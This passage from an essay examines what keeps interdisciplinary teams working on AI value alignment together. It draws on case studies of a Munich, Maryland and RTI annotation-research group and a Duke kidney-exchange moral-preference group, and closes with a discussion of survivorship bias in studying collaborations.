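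Boix Mansilla and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only prestigious networks that were considered successful. The funders helped to choose them, and CIFAR paid for the research. Lamont directed a CIFAR programme and belonged to one of the networks, although she did not collect or analyse the data about it. Some networks were only a year old, too new to show whether they would last. Members did describe collaborations that had gone badly, and blamed changing membership, disrespect, and the lack of anyone who could bring the group back to its aims. But people may remember a failure as more personal than it was, and a group whose experiments work will find it easier to stay friendly.

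### What the National Academies recommend

In 2025, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research on scientific teams in *The Science and Practice of Team Science*. They reported that good teams don't form by themselves, but that most of the evidence on how to build them comes from teams outside science.

Their advice includes developing a shared language, writing a team charter and meeting regularly to discuss what went well or badly. For a project on preference data, a charter could specify who may change a question after the pilot, which information about annotators the team will publish, and what happens to the data if someone leaves. A charter takes little effort to write, but no trial has shown that it keeps joint alignment teams together.

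The National Academies also want funders to let scientists spend grants on travel, meetings, training and staff who aren't researchers. A team on a tight budget is likely to cut these coordination costs first. The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, welcomed the recommendations in July 2025. Gill (2025) wrote in *Bridging Recommendations from the NASEM Team Science Report and CRA/CCC Best Practices* that the consortium's own guidance on interdisciplinary computing research echoed and amplified them.

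Large studies of scientific teams are scarce partly because scientists are reluctant to take part. The National Academies list several possible reasons, including busy schedules and doubts about whether survey research is valid. A survey methodologist on an engineering team may face the same doubts from her colleagues.

### Trading zones, boundary objects and service roles

Scholars of science have several ideas about how people can work together without fully agreeing. The historian Peter Galison proposed the "trading zone" in *Image and Logic* (1997), after studying physicists and engineers who worked on radar and particle physics. He compared them to peoples who meet in a border region and develop a simple language for trade. Each side can exchange goods without knowing how the other ultimately values them.

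The group that tested five labelling screens did something similar when it coined the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effects of data collection on labels and models. The group's paper, *Annotation Sensitivity*, leaves open what these effects are. If each tweet has a true label, the screens add noise. If the labels from every screen are equally valid, changing the screen changes the concept, which the paper calls "researcher-induced concept drift". An engineer may find the first reading natural, and a methodologist the second. They could still measure the effect together, but sharing a term doesn't guarantee that they will agree on what to do next. Someone who sees noise will want to remove it, while someone who sees two valid concepts will want to keep both.

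A boundary object is something that several groups use for different purposes while it remains recognisably the same. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989, in a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley, where amateur collectors, trappers and zoologists all handled the same specimens. A preference dataset can be a boundary object for social scientists and machine-learning researchers if it contains what each group needs.

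| Column in the dataset | Use to an engineer | Use to a survey methodologist |
|---|---|---|
| The answers and the annotator's choice | Train a reward model | See which answers divide people |
| A code for each annotator | Keep one person's choices out of both the training and test data | Check whether people contradict themselves |
| Age, education and country | Test how well the model predicts each group | Weight the sample |
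| Screen design and position in the session | Often none | Estimate the effects of layout and order |

A developer who keeps only the first row of this table can still train a reward model, but the methodologist can no longer do most of her work. The five-screen dataset avoids this problem because the group published 44,900 individual judgments of tweets, along with the annotators' demographics and its code. Publishing only the majority verdict on each tweet for each screen would have left 15,000 verdicts and no way to tell who had disagreed.

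Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys describe a less equal arrangement in *Logics of Interdisciplinarity* (2008). In what they call the subordination-service mode, one discipline supplies what another lacks, and the second decides what it needs. For example, an AI company might ask a survey researcher to find 1,000 raters who match the census and ask them a fixed question. If she thinks the question is misleading, it isn't her job to change it. A machine-learning engineer can end up in the same position when a survey team asks them to train a model for the last table in a paper.

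Researchers who help choose the questions are harder to replace than those who only supply labels, because they know why earlier studies were designed as they were. A company that wants only labels can switch to a cheaper supplier or to a language model that imitates annotators. Such service work can still continue for years if somebody pays for it, so a long relationship doesn't prove that a project is joint.

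### The group in Munich, Maryland and RTI

Two of the researchers behind the five-screen experiment, Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, had worked together long before they studied AI. In 2011, they published an experiment on fieldworkers who list addresses for surveys. Workers who started from an existing list tended to trust it too much and leave its mistakes in place. In 2025, their group published its working paper on nearly the same problem among annotators who check answers that an AI has filled in.

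The group began its work on labelling with an experiment on hate speech in 2022, followed by the five-screen experiment in 2023. When Eckman listed the group's members in December 2025, they were the same six people who had written the 2023 study. Eckman works at the University of Maryland, Christoph Kern, Bolei Ma and Jacob Beck work at LMU Munich, and Rob Chew works at RTI International, a non-profit research institute in North Carolina. Kreuter has posts at both universities, so she shares an employer with everyone except Chew. Cummings and Kiesler's results suggest that a member with such ties is useful, but also that the group might have trouble if Kreuter left.

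Beck and Ma were doctoral students in Munich when the work began, and Beck was first author of the papers on the order of tweets and on pre-filled answers. Junior researchers often don't get that kind of credit from joint work. The group also reused the same 3,000 tweets to test PAIR, the method of copying labels from under-represented groups. Eckman planned a short course on the subject for May 2026 and an online course for June, which may pass the methods on to people outside the group.

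Permanent public funding for the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where Kreuter is a principal investigator, makes the group more secure, but it doesn't cover the researchers in the United States or guarantee posts for former students. The funding for each experiment is not fully documented. Eckman worked at RTI before she moved to Maryland, and the link with RTI continued. The group isn't known to have lost a major grant or a leader, so it's unclear whether it would survive such a loss.

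### Who should get the kidney?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer began working together at Duke University. Sinnott-Armstrong is a philosopher, Borg a neuroscientist who studies moral judgment, and Conitzer a computer scientist who also held professorships in economics and philosophy there. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave Conitzer $200,000 for a project on building ethics into AI. Two years later, the three and their co-authors published *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed, among other things, that a machine could learn from people's judgments about moral dilemmas.

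They tried this on kidney exchange. Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type. An exchange program matches such pairs so that each donor can give to a stranger and each patient gets a kidney. An algorithm chooses the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several combinations often allow the same number, so the algorithm needs a way to break the tie.

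Rachel Freedman, then a student at Duke, led *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), with Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and John Dickerson, a computer scientist at Maryland. The team first asked people which facts about a patient should matter. It then made up eight patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before they fell ill (rare or heavy), and other health problems (none or skin cancer in remission). Other participants saw pairs of these patients and chose who should get the only kidney.

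From the choices, the team estimated a weight w for each kind of patient, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{patient } i \text{ is chosen over patient } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

If one patient has a weight of 1 and another 0.25, the model predicts that people will choose the first patient 80% of the time. Reward models use the same formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of a weight. The algorithm still found the combinations with the most kidney transplants and used the weights only to choose among them, so the public's preferences could change who got a kidney but not how many people did. In simulations, patients with low weights were less likely to get a kidney.

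The formula assumes that people always have a preference, however weak. In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), Duncan McElfresh, a doctoral student at Maryland, and colleagues from the same network let participants flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. The team compared several mathematical accounts of why people might flip, drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics. One person may flip because the patients are too similar, and another because each patient has a strong claim of a different kind. A developer who treats every flip as a tie loses the reason behind it.

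Another assumption was that people would give the same answer on another day. Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues, including all three founders, tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking the same people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time on average. They changed more often when they found a decision hard or took longer over it. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar inconsistency in ratings of chatbots, but they used data that others had collected for another purpose. The kidney study measured inconsistency directly by repeating the same questions in a different order.

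In 2025, Keswani, the founders and others published interviews with 20 people about how they had chosen between patients. Some used simple rules to make the decision easier, some changed their minds, and some weren't confident in their answers. Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that assigning one fixed weight to each kind of patient leaves out a lot of how people decide.

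In its later papers, the group found faults in the method it had used in 2018. Another team could have done this work, but the founders already had the patients, the questions and the earlier model, and knew which assumptions they had made to simplify it. A group that breaks up after its first paper may never test its assumptions.

Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 2022 but kept publishing with the other two, and his new colleague Hoda Heidari joined the kidney studies. In 2024, the three founders published *Moral AI*, a book for general readers. That November, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI is funding research into 'AI morality'* that OpenAI was paying for work by Sinnott-Armstrong and Borg under a three-year, $1 million grant due to end in 2025. No replacement funding has been confirmed.

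| Sign of durability | Munich, Maryland and RTI | The kidney group |
|---|---|---|
| Joint publication | 2022 to 2025 on labelling; Eckman and Kreuter since at least 2011 | 2017 to 2025 |
| Posts | Kreuter works at both universities; permanent funding for the Munich centre | The founders are professors at Duke and Carnegie Mellon |
| Shared material | Public data and code, which the group has reused | The same kind of kidney choice in every study |
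| Losses survived | Eckman's change of employer | Conitzer's move; the end of the 2015 grant |

By these signs, the kidney group has lasted longer and survived more difficulties. The Munich group has made its data easier for others to use, which may matter more if either group breaks up. In both, senior researchers with secure jobs worked with students on a problem narrow enough to study repeatedly. Neither group controls a commercial model or, as far as is known, the rules of a real kidney exchange, so both have lasted with little power to put their findings into practice.

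### Relationships with officials

Academics who want to influence AI policy often hear that they should "translate" their findings into plain language. Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer (2025) argue in *Troubling translation* that this isn't enough. They studied two attempts to connect researchers with government. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium brought companies, universities and non-profits together to advise a federal institute on AI, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative is a network in which researchers and officials learn from one another. They found that in both cases research reached policy through relationships as well as clear explanation.

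Suppose a survey methodologist sends an agency a memo saying that yes-or-no questions encourage people to say yes. An official may understand it but have no use for it that month. If the two already know each other, the official can call her when the agency is drafting a test for chatbots, and she can learn which parts of the draft the agency can still change. Oduro and her co-authors recommend that academics use the government's existing channels for bringing in researchers, which many academics don't know about.

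Two cases can't show how much relationships matter compared with money, timing or political support. Three of the four researchers also worked at Data & Society, the research institute that convenes the Collaborative, so they knew the Collaborative from the inside but also had a reason to value it. The study concerns the gap between research and government, which may differ from that between two disciplines. Relationships with officials are also fragile. In June 2025, the US government renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its mission. When contacts move to another job, they take much of the relationship with them.

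### Projects that ended

Studying only the projects that survived can't show why they survived. Suppose that 100 joint projects start, that members get on well in 80 of them, and that a fifth of the projects last ten years whether or not the members get on. Members will then have got on well in 16 of the 20 projects that lasted and 64 of the 80 that ended, which is 80% in both cases. A researcher who interviews only the survivors won't see that the two rates are the same, and may conclude that getting on well kept those projects going.

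The kidney group and the group in Munich, Maryland and RTI may have lasted because of their long friendships, narrow problems and shared data, but other groups may have had all three and still broken up. Those groups are hard to find because researchers seldom publish the fact that they have stopped working together.

A few collaborations appear to have ended. Regular meetings followed OpenAI's 2019 plan, but there is no public record of them after that year, and both people who wrote the plan later left the company. Ought, a non-profit, paid people to test whether a group could answer a hard question by splitting it into small parts. It then built Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, which became a separate company in 2023. The people in Ought's experiments stood in for machines, so the experiments probably became less useful once language models could do some of the same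 tasks.

NESCent, the evolutionary biology centre, closed in 2015 after its NSF funding ended, but people still use Dryad, a public archive of research data that it helped to create. This is a reason for a joint project on human values to put its questionnaire, data and code in a public archive from the start, while someone is still paid to document them.

A better study would choose its projects before anyone knew which would last. Cummings and Kiesler came closer to this than Boix Mansilla and colleagues, because they studied hundreds of funded projects, not only admired ones. In alignment research, a small study could start with the ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. All ten received equal grants at about the same time, and their names are public. A researcher could find out which teams still work together and which lost their funding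 or a leader, and ask the rest why they stopped. Ten teams are too few for statistical analysis, but the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has about 60 grants, and its staff could record now how each team divides its work and how often it meets.
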